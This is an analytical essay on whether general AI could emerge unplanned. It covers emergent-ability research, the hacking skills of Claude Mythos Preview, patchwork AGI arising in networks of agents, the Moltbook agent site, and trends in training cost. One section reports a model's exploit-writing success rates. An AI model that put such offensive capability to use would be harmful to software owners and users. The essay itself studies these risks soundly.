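A developer who isn't looking for general ability is more likely to be surprised by it if it appears suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases that looked like jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over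 several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On a collection of 57 exams in subjects such as history and law, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Experts can misjudge why a model fails. When given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, the same general kind of model as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute, and it did better than chance.

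Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. They assumed that the penalty for each word-piece falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

penalty = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

The chance p of getting one piece right is then e^(−penalty), which also changes smoothly. But an arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's errors on different digits are independent, its chance of getting a k-digit answer right is p^k. For a five-digit answer, this gives:

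| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

All three columns describe the same models, but the middle one appears to show arithmetic ability emerging suddenly, while the outer two appear to show steady improvement.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested on real models whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When GPT-3's sums were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. Under the original strict scoring, but with many more test questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In a large public collection of tests where others had reported jumps, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, both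 all-or-nothing.

This accounts for a lot of the evidence, but probably not all of it. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that smooth measures improve before accuracy does, but argued that partial credit doesn't explain jumps on tests where a model only picks a category. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checked this more directly by testing models on two large sets of exam questions during training. It scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit. Performance still rose sharply once the pretraining penalty had fallen below a certain level.

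Some tasks also have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. It is hard to know how many useful skills resemble this problem. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models under continuous measures of what happens inside them.

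*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually with model size, while any single run may still jump. A firm that trains one model sees only one of these runs. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

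For premise 1, it doesn't matter much who is right, because an ability can arrive gradually without anybody having planned it. Suddenness matters more for whether a developer gets a warning, and Schaeffer's result is only partly reassuring about that. A model that gets four digits out of five right is useless to someone who wants correct sums, so in practice the ability may still arrive quite suddenly. A careful tester could see it coming by measuring the right thing, but only for abilities the developer has thought to measure.

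### The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the deliberate developers, reported a more consequential case than GPT-2's French. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

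Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, they ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

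An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), supports part of this. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence for an advance in finding flaws is weaker. Companies that used the model reported far more flaws than usual, but they had also started spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data.

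"Did not explicitly train" means only that hacking was not a target of the training. The model may still have read a great deal about hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models among the training data. This mixture probably includes plenty of published exploits. Hacking is also very close to skills that Anthropic did want the model to have. A programmer repairing a memory error has to work out which input triggers it, and an attacker needs to know the same thing. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements help the model both to patch flaws and to exploit them.

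The case is still the best evidence for premise 1, because it involves a dangerous skill and a training task that many firms would choose for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that only wanted an excellent artificial programmer would probably have ended up with an excellent hacker too. Going from programming to something like running a political campaign would be a much longer step.

Mythos Preview also has the same limitation as GPT-2. Anthropic meant it to be general, and tested it for hacking because the company already considered that a danger. In none of these cases did a developer want a narrow product and end up with a general system. The cases are evidence of unplanned abilities, but unplanned AGI would require a great many such abilities at once, in a system that nobody meant to be general.

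### Does training on mathematics or code carry over?

Experiments with narrower training give a better idea of what might happen at a firm with narrow aims. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in the other areas.

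The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone and varied only the method. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things. Copies that learned by reinforcement learning did well across the other subjects too. This makes accidental generality somewhat more plausible, because a firm would use reinforcement learning to maximise profit or clicks. However, the researchers' measurements suggest that reinforcement learning does well partly because it disturbs the model's existing abilities less. Qwen3-14B had already learned from a huge variety of text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training on mathematics could make a narrow system general.

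*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) examined an earlier stage of training, comparing models pretrained with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning about ordinary language, an apparently unrelated skill, by up to 8.2% in relative terms. The benefit was real but modest, and the rest of the training data was again ordinary text. In both studies, narrow training seems to extend or preserve generality that came from elsewhere.

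### Brooks and the flying machines

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told people worried about AI to relax. He used the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by a company he had founded. A Roomba finds its way around furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it has no idea that houses or people exist. Brooks argued that programs of that time could sort pictures of cats from other pictures without any grasp of what a cat is or what would follow if they were wrong, and that more computing power alone would not turn them into intelligent beings.

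Brooks compared this with flight. People had been building winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that landing required mathematical work on how wings stall. Faster computers helped, but nobody succeeded by "pouring more computation onto flying". Brooks expected general intelligence to need thousands of scientists and, most likely, centuries. If that were right, nobody would build it by accident while writing a spam program.

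MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) accepted the point about computation as "entirely correct" but disputed the claim that human-level AI was centuries away. Brooks had argued that nobody can predict when it will arrive, and then predicted that it was very far away. Not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that it is very hard. Someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts at flight had good reason to be sceptical, but would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft were centuries away.

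The estimate of centuries now looks much too pessimistic. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by working out how two apparently harmless mistakes could combine. This is reasoning about what follows from what, which Brooks thought machine learning did not provide. MIRI may even have conceded too much about computation. PaLM passed the test that GPT-3 had failed, mostly because Google used a larger model and more compute. The experts had expected this to require a new design.

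Brooks was still right that computation alone isn't enough. The largest computer in the world would learn nothing general from chess, and language models needed a suitable kind of network, a great deal of human writing and years of work on training methods. But whether AGI could be built by accident depends less on how much thought it takes than on who has to do the thinking. In 2014 a company would have had to make those discoveries itself, and would almost certainly have noticed. Researchers trying to build general systems have since made many of those discoveries and published a good share of them, so a company with narrower aims can use the results without understanding much of the reasoning behind them.

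### Drexler's services and the pull towards generality

Another objection is that people don't need a general system, so they would get one only by choosing to build it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed this view in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictured AI as a growing collection of services. One service might translate documents and another might design computer chips. Each would have a limited job and limited resources, and would stop once it had delivered a result. Other services would automate AI research and produce new services whenever people needed them.

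Such a collection could in principle do anything a single general agent could. (Whether the collection as a whole might become dangerous is a separate question.) A single agent with general ability and long-term goals would be one more product, and Drexler thought there would be little practical reason to build it. On this view, nobody would build a general agent by accident while improving a translation service, because the improvements would only make the service better at translating.

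The main problem with building a separate system for each service is cost. Under the methods common before GPT-2, each service needed its own training examples, like the 127,000 questions and answers that the reading systems used. The GPT-2 paper noted that the two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many language tasks had combined only 10 and 17 tasks, and that hundreds or thousands might be needed. Continuing to produce those datasets by hand would be very hard. A general model spreads the cost of one expensive training run over every task, and can often do a new task from a written instruction.

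*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) goes further. It accepts that someone could in principle build a narrow system to perform open-heart surgery in a messy, ordinary operating theatre, or to do all the work of one hard science, but predicts that people will first find out how to build general reasoners that can do these things. MIRI had also mentioned economic incentives to make AI more powerful and general.

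These incentives don't apply everywhere. For a company that filters a billion emails a day, a small program that only recognises spam costs far less to run than a large language model. Narrow systems will probably remain in use wherever the work is repetitive and changes slowly. The incentives to build general systems are strongest where the work is varied and customers keep asking for something new. Training for that kind of work is also the most likely to teach skills that carry over to other tasks.

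Drexler's claim that someone must choose to build a general agent is harder to dismiss, but the choice has become much smaller than it was in 2019. A company might now rent a general model and turn it into an agent that answers customers' emails. Later the company might add a memory, because customers dislike repeating themselves, then permission to issue refunds, and then the ability to start jobs without waiting for a request. Somebody approves each step for a sensible reason, and none of them looks like a decision to build AGI. Drexler's objection therefore works well against the idea that a narrow program might suddenly become general, but it is much weaker against the possibility that a company gets there gradually through steps like these.

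### Evolution, and building without understanding

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it had no aim. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points out that natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for astrophysics, yet their brains were capable of it. Abilities that helped people survive and deal with each other also worked on problems none of them had ever met. This is the strongest reason to think that premise 1 is possible in principle.

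The example of human evolution is weaker as a guide to what a company might do. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet of competing organisms, and only one surviving species developed astrophysics. It is hard to tell from a single success whether general intelligence is a likely result of such a process or a fluke.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed doing something similar on purpose. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, he contrasts this with the usual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then try to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would automatically search for better network designs and better ways of learning. It would also generate the environments in which its systems learn, so that the challenges keep changing as the systems improve.

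Clune wants general AI, so if the proposal succeeded, the result would not be an accident. But the researchers would design only the search that produces the mind, and they might understand the mind itself no better than a cattle breeder understands genetics. That is close to what Yudkowsky feared in the story of the button.

A developer who isn't trying to build general intelligence could still use the same kind of search. A video game studio, for example, might want opponents that keep surprising its players, and let a program generate new levels and opponents together. The studio would then have a varied, constantly changing training task without having set out to find one. It would probably stop long before anything general appeared, because such searches are expensive and players only need opponents that are fun to beat.

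## Can general ability arise among many systems with no overall designer?

Something like Drexler's collection of AI services might form without a plan, as companies connect their agents to each other's for ordinary business reasons. If the resulting network could do most intellectual tasks, it would be an AGI that none of those companies had aimed for or built alone.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability held by a network of agents, none of which is general alone. They work at Google DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI deliberately. They start from the observation that AI models are uneven and may reason at PhD level on a hard problem, then fail at an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around the model, so one agent may be able to do what another cannot.

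Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group could produce:

- Agent A takes the request, divides up the work and later combines the results.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
- Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.

Four agents that write financial reports are still a narrow system. For the system to be general, Agent A would have to find a different team for each new kind of request, such as searching patents or planning a wedding. That requires some way for agents to discover what others can do, pass work to them and perhaps pay them. Two shared protocols already cover part of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents coordinate directly. Connecting 100 agents to 200 tools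 could take 20,000 separate pieces of software without a common standard, but only 300 adapters with one, since each agent and each tool needs just one. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves.

They also expect firms to want many cheap specialists, because the best model costs too much for most jobs. This is compatible with the economic pull towards general models, since a firm can rent a cheap general model and specialise it with instructions and tools. How fast the network grows depends on the cost of fitting agents into a business. Electricity and computers took a long time to raise productivity because firms had to reorganise around them. If agents are as hard to adopt, the network will stay sparse. If connecting them becomes almost free, it could grow faster than people build safeguards.

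Tomašev and colleagues allow that the transition could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program that decides which agent gets which task. Suppose a job needs six handovers and the orchestrator picks a suitable agent half the time. It will get all six right in under 2% of jobs. An orchestrator that is right 95% of the time will do so in about 74% of jobs, even though no agent has learned anything new. The network might not need a central orchestrator if agents can find and hire each other directly.

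People could supply abilities that the network lacks. The paper's first version mentions legal standing, established trust and a physical body, and adds that the people involved may not know the wider purpose of their work. Counting such help comes close to making the hypothesis trivial, since people with computers can already do everything that people can do. Under the stricter revised version, a network with human helpers counts only in a weaker sense, and only if it sets the objectives, coordinates the work and gives the helpers narrow jobs.

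In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that developers who deliberately built AGI out of modules "would naturally be thinking about" safeguards, and gave this as a reason to concentrate on networks that nobody planned. The revision says only that such developers "would in principle have the opportunity" to add safeguards. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a laboratory might not take the opportunity. The paper's other reason for its focus is that people may not immediately recognise an unplanned AGI, in which case nobody would know that it needed safeguards. The paper proposes some for the network itself, such as a verified owner for every agent and automatic halts when activity spikes. But somebody has to run the market that enforces these rules, so the rules would need to be in place before the network outgrew them.

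### From Vinge's networks to the financial system

The idea is much older than language models. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise, including that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The patchwork hypothesis is less mysterious because it requires only that the network gets the work done, not that anything in it is awake.

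In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Gharbawi applies this idea to financial markets. Gharbawi works in the Bank's Fintech Hub, but the post does not represent the Bank's view. Gharbawi argues that AGI may be more likely to emerge from many specialised agents than as one powerful machine, and that most discussions of AGI assume a single machine. Ants, for example, coordinate through scent trails without a leader, and no single neuron is intelligent.

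Gharbawi concedes that existing distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. The analogies are also weaker evidence than they seem. An ant colony can do things that no single ant can, but only within a narrow range of tasks such as foraging and nest-building, so it is evidence of collective ability rather than general ability. The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is more useful. Interactions among firms can produce a disaster that is hard to predict from any one firm, so regulators have reason to study networks of trading agents even if those networks never become generally intelligent.

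### Groups against a lone agent with the same budget

A group of agents usually does more computing than one agent, so a higher score doesn't show that cooperation helped. In *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026), a mixed group of models beat its strongest member, Hermes-4-405B. But only the group used a process of critique and aggregation, so the extra computing might explain the whole gain.

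Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with groups of agents on questions that required several linked facts. Both had the same number of tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning. The groups worked in five ways, including debate and a planner with a chain of workers. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

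Their explanation uses a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a lone agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A group can still catch up if the lone agent uses its material badly, as models often do when there is a lot of it. The argument also assumes that one agent can see everything, which is often false when the agents belong to different companies.

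*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. It compared groups of four identical agents with as many independent agents as the same amount of computing could run. The strictest comparison counts the independent agents as successful if any one of them is right. No vote or judge that picks among their answers can beat that score, so a group that does must have gained something from interacting.

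| Task | How the group worked | Group correct | At least one independent agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions that every agent sees in full | Two rounds of debate | 90% | 95% |
| Decisions with the key facts split among agents | Two rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
| Decisions with the key facts split among agents | Each passes on its own facts | 96% | 65% |
| A collection of documents too large for one agent | Agents organise themselves | 20% | 17% |
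| A collection of documents too large for one agent | Researchers assign the reading | 93% | 17% |

Groups did far better than independent agents when they pooled facts that no single member had in full. But a lone agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, so the groups had mainly overcome a handicap the researchers imposed by dividing the facts. Companies impose the same handicap on each other for good reasons. A bank won't hand its customer records to a stranger's agent, but it might let its own agent answer a narrow question about them.

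The last two rows give less support to the idea that AGI could arise without a designer. The same kind of agent went from 20% to 93% once somebody told it which documents to read. In another experiment, agents sometimes organised themselves. Each could read one message and could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything, and letting agents transfer allowances raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. Nobody had assigned that role, although the researchers had written the rules that made it possible. These groups used as much computing as about 21 independent agents, and two thirds of it went on coordination. With four of the five other models tested, no agent ever took on this role, and with the fifth, one rarely did.

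The kind of task matters at least as much as how the agents are organised. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group design, with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which resembles the report in Tomašev's example, a group with an orchestrator scored 63% against 35% for a lone agent. Its members could look into regulation, news and company accounts at the same time. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the lone agent scored 57%, while the group designs scored between 17% and 35%. A patchwork that was good at research but bad at long plans would have a serious gap in its general ability.

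These groups were mostly copies of one model, whereas the hypothesis depends on agents with different strengths. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had teams of four different models discuss each question for four rounds. On standard AI tests, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member, despite using more computing. Telling the teams who the expert was did not solve the problem, because the models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Assigning roles may work better than open discussion. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), some teams that mixed two models beat the best single-model team at the same cost, though others did worse, most clearly at repairing software.

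### What happened on Moltbook

Agents outside the laboratory got a chance to organise themselves in 2026. Peter Steinberger and a community of programmers built OpenClaw, which they describe as a "Personal AI Assistant". An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer and responds to messages, so it is a fair example of the better Siri on hairyfigment's list. Matt Schlicht created Moltbook, a discussion site where such agents read, post and comment. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the site prompts them to visit about every four hours. Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to Reuters, as cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). An assistant and a discussion site are ordinary products, so if general ability had emerged there, it would have been a good example of accidental development.

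*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name, so the posts that some people took as signs of general ability in the site's first days may have been written by people. Harlan Stewart of MIRI found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The number of registered agents was also misleading. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports an investigation by the security firm Wiz that found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. Only 184,909 agents posted or commented between the launch in January and 6 October. The number active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

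*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for collective intelligence by posting problems through agents that looked like ordinary members. Of 2,158 very hard exam questions, 98.4% got no comments. Only 0.19% got a comment containing the right answer, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. The researchers then posted school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered across several comments. Most of these posts got no reply either, but 11 of the 12 agents that attempted an answer were right. Even threads where agents only had to continue a count usually got no response.

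So the agents could combine information but had little reason to. Agents on Moltbook don't have to answer anyone's post, whereas agents in a patchwork AGI would do jobs for each other because their owners would benefit. Moltbook is therefore good evidence against the idea that general ability appears once enough agents can talk to each other, but it is weak evidence about a market where agents work for hire.

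Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) say in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* that the structure of agents' conversations limits their collective intelligence. A few popular agents broadcast to commenters who ignore each other, and 93.5% of posts got no reply in the period studied. They argue that better connections would matter more than smarter agents. But their simulations model how a norm spreads through a population, which is quite different from solving problems. Their main measure of structure also hardly varied across 22 models, but this was close to guaranteed because they had fixed in advance which agents could talk to which.

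### Errors along a chain

A network that passes work from agent to agent can also pass on mistakes. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and a single error ruins the job, 36% of jobs succeed. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra computing that coordination failures caused. By this measure, they report, errors grew 17.2-fold in groups whose members worked without checking each other, and 4.4-fold where an orchestrator reviewed the work. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

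Checking the work would reduce these errors. If a reviewer at every step catches and corrects four errors in five, the 20-step job succeeds about 82% of the time. But this assumes that the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the worker, and He and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to do so. An open network would also need someone to pay for the reviews. Errors therefore limit what a patchwork without careful checking could do, and a patchwork that overcame them would look somewhat more designed.

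### A market without a goal

People who fear AGI usually worry about a system that pursues a goal and gathers resources to achieve it. A market can feed a city without having any goal, so a capable network of agents might not be dangerous in that way.

Tomašev and colleagues offer a partial reply by distinguishing two kinds of network. One resembles a company, which can hold aims that differ from those of its employees. If an orchestrator accepts a goal and hires agents to pursue it, the usual argument applies to the whole group for as long as the job lasts. The other resembles a stock market, where prices combine the decisions of traders who each want something different. This kind can still do harm. Pricing algorithms, for instance, can learn to keep prices high without communicating, which would hurt customers but fall far short of the catastrophe that premise 5 requires.

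Critics of distributed AGI also expect its parts to develop conflicting goals and break it up. Gharbawi answers that human societies manage such conflicts through shared norms and institutions. But courts and regulators take a great deal of deliberate work, and if a network needed equivalents, somebody would probably have to build them. There is slight evidence that agents can develop norms unaided. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms. However, developers train models to be wary of such instructions, so each agent might have objected even if no norms had developed among them.

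### How much of the ability belongs to one model?

Perhaps the most awkward possibility for the hypothesis is that most agents in the patchwork may run on the same model. The agents on Moltbook all use OpenClaw, and Li and colleagues identify GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most capable and frequently used models behind them. If a thousand agents running on the same model pass a test of generality together, researchers could give a single copy of that model all their tools and data and repeat the test. If the copy also passes, the AGI came from the laboratory that trained the model, and the network only revealed it.

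The copy might well fail, because it can't keep everything in view at once and no company would give it everyone's data and permissions. If it did fail, the network would have added something of its own. Work by He and colleagues offers some support for this. They repeatedly trained a group on its own successful work, and its score on problems whose facts were split among the members rose from 51% to 89% over five generations. A member working alone stayed below 18% throughout. The improvement was not spontaneous, because the researchers ran the training and chose which versions to keep, but it shows that a group can improve a great deal while its members, tested separately, show little change.

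Even so, the models have to be good enough to cooperate without already being general themselves. Weaker models seldom organised themselves in He's experiments, and Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen results on the kinds of task where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A patchwork also has less to add as single models improve. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but agents now often finish tasks that would take a day or more.

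A network of rented models benefits from the laboratories' progress, since its members can switch to each new model on the day it goes on sale. But a laboratory can use its models before selling them, and can deliberately connect thousands of copies. To become the first AGI, the network would need something that a laboratory couldn't reproduce in-house, most likely access to other companies' private information.

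## Would developers who aim at AGI get there first?

The first AGI will be an accident only if someone who isn't trying to build it does so before several very rich companies that are. Manfred objected in 2015 that people who know enough to make AGI by mistake know enough to make it on purpose, and this is still the best reason to doubt that the first AGI will be an accident. hairyfigment replied that someone might make a lot of money from the knowledge before anyone could tell that it was enough for AGI.

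They also disagreed about who would do the work. Manfred expected most of it to come from people with no immediate profit in mind, as with other research, and thought that academics or rival governments would then finish it deliberately. hairyfigment saw no credible academic project, and thought a government would be more likely to pursue weapons or a program that looks for security threats than AGI itself. Companies have since taken the lead, and money is a large part of the reason, which fits hairyfigment's view better. But the leading companies say they want AGI, so Manfred was right that developers would pursue it deliberately.

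hairyfigment's reply needs a delay between a firm's discovery of the method and the laboratories' first attempt to use it. If the firm publishes, the delay will probably be short, because laboratories employ people who read new papers and test whatever looks promising. A trading firm has more reason to keep quiet, since a method of predicting prices stops paying once competitors have it.

One trading firm has already had the means to build general models. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, bought thousands of advanced chips and used AI to trade shares, but its trading programs did not turn into general AI. The general models came from DeepSeek, a separate company that High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up in 2023 with AGI as its stated aim. This is only one case, but the fund had chips, good programmers and a reason for secrecy, and general ability still came from a deliberate decision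 to pursue it.

### Fission and mousepox

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements of about the same weight. They found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had probably split uranium in 1934 without realising it, so physicists had been producing fission and misreading the results for about four years. hairyfigment's reply depends on a similar delay.

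But nobody built a bomb by accident during those four years, or afterwards. Natural uranium won't explode like a bomb, so the builders needed either a rare form of uranium, which is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which they had to make in reactors. The American project employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion at the time. People who wanted a chain reaction also took up the discovery quickly. Leo Szilard had been thinking about one since 1933, and within weeks of the news physicists in several countries were looking into it.

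Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra wanted to control plagues of mice by making the animals infertile. They altered a mousepox virus to provoke an immune reaction against mouse eggs, and added a gene that they expected to strengthen the reaction. Instead, the altered virus disabled part of the animals' defences. It killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and many that the researchers had vaccinated. The team, which had used ordinary laboratory methods and a modest budget, published the result in 2001. Other virologists soon argued that the team could have predicted it.

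Much of the difference comes from the starting material. The Canberra team began with a virus that could already kill, and a small change made it deadlier, whereas the bomb's builders began with ore. A firm that adds memory and tools to a nearly general model is closer to the Canberra team, because somebody else has already done the hard part, while a firm that trains a model from scratch is closer to the bomb's builders.

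This comparison supports the later-arrival version more than the first-arrival version. An accident that followed the mousepox pattern could produce the first AGI only while nearly general models are available and AGI isn't. During that time, the laboratories would be adding memory and tools to the same models, or to better ones they had not yet released.

### What a leading model costs

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover far more than a single training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a better guide to what a newcomer would need, as it estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

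Laboratories seldom publish how much compute went into a new model, so outsiders mostly follow the overall trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites growth of 4.5 times a year in the training compute of leading models, and guesses that the rate will fall to about 3.5, partly because training runs can't keep getting longer. Even at the lower rate, the largest training run would grow more than 40-fold in three years, so a firm with a fixed budget would quickly fall behind.

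Firms that follow the leaders can spend much less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3 with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, while Meta's took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. At $2 an hour, those runs would cost about $5.6 million and $62 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, so the full cost of developing each model was higher. Still, many advertising and trading firms could afford $5.6 million. A small budget doesn't rule out training a good model, but the models such a firm could afford are mostly ones that others have already surpassed.

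### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ten halvings bring the requirement down to about a thousandth, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the time needed is:

10 × 8.4 months = 84 months, or seven years

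On this estimate, a model that costs $500 million to train now would cost about $500,000 in seven years, even if chips got no cheaper. If chips also delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year, the cost would fall that far in about five and a half years.

GPT-2 provides a rough check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019. Seven years later, a model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a saving of about 600 times. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tries to divide up the saving in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026:

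- 8-fold from better training data
- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips

Byrnes offers this split as a plausible guess. If it is right, factors other than cheaper hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, halving it about every 13 months. That is slower than halving every 8.4 months, but inside the interval.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year once training after the pretraining stage is included, but stresses that the evidence is poor, with published estimates for pretraining running from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly other developers can match an ability once someone has it, but forecasts about 20 times over the next year.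 A commenter objected that the 60-fold figure depends mostly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without being exceptionally efficient.

| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Time to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times | 7 years (3.7 to 12) |
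| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3 years (1.8 to 10) |
| MIRI, for developers who are catching up | 20 times (2 to 200) | 2.3 years (1.3 to 10) |

The ranges in the first row come from a 95% interval, and those in the other two rows come from 80% intervals. All three intervals are too wide for the middle figure to be a sound basis for planning.

The price of getting work done by AI may be more relevant for a firm that doesn't want to train models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes two years and eight months.

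### Savings that depend on scale

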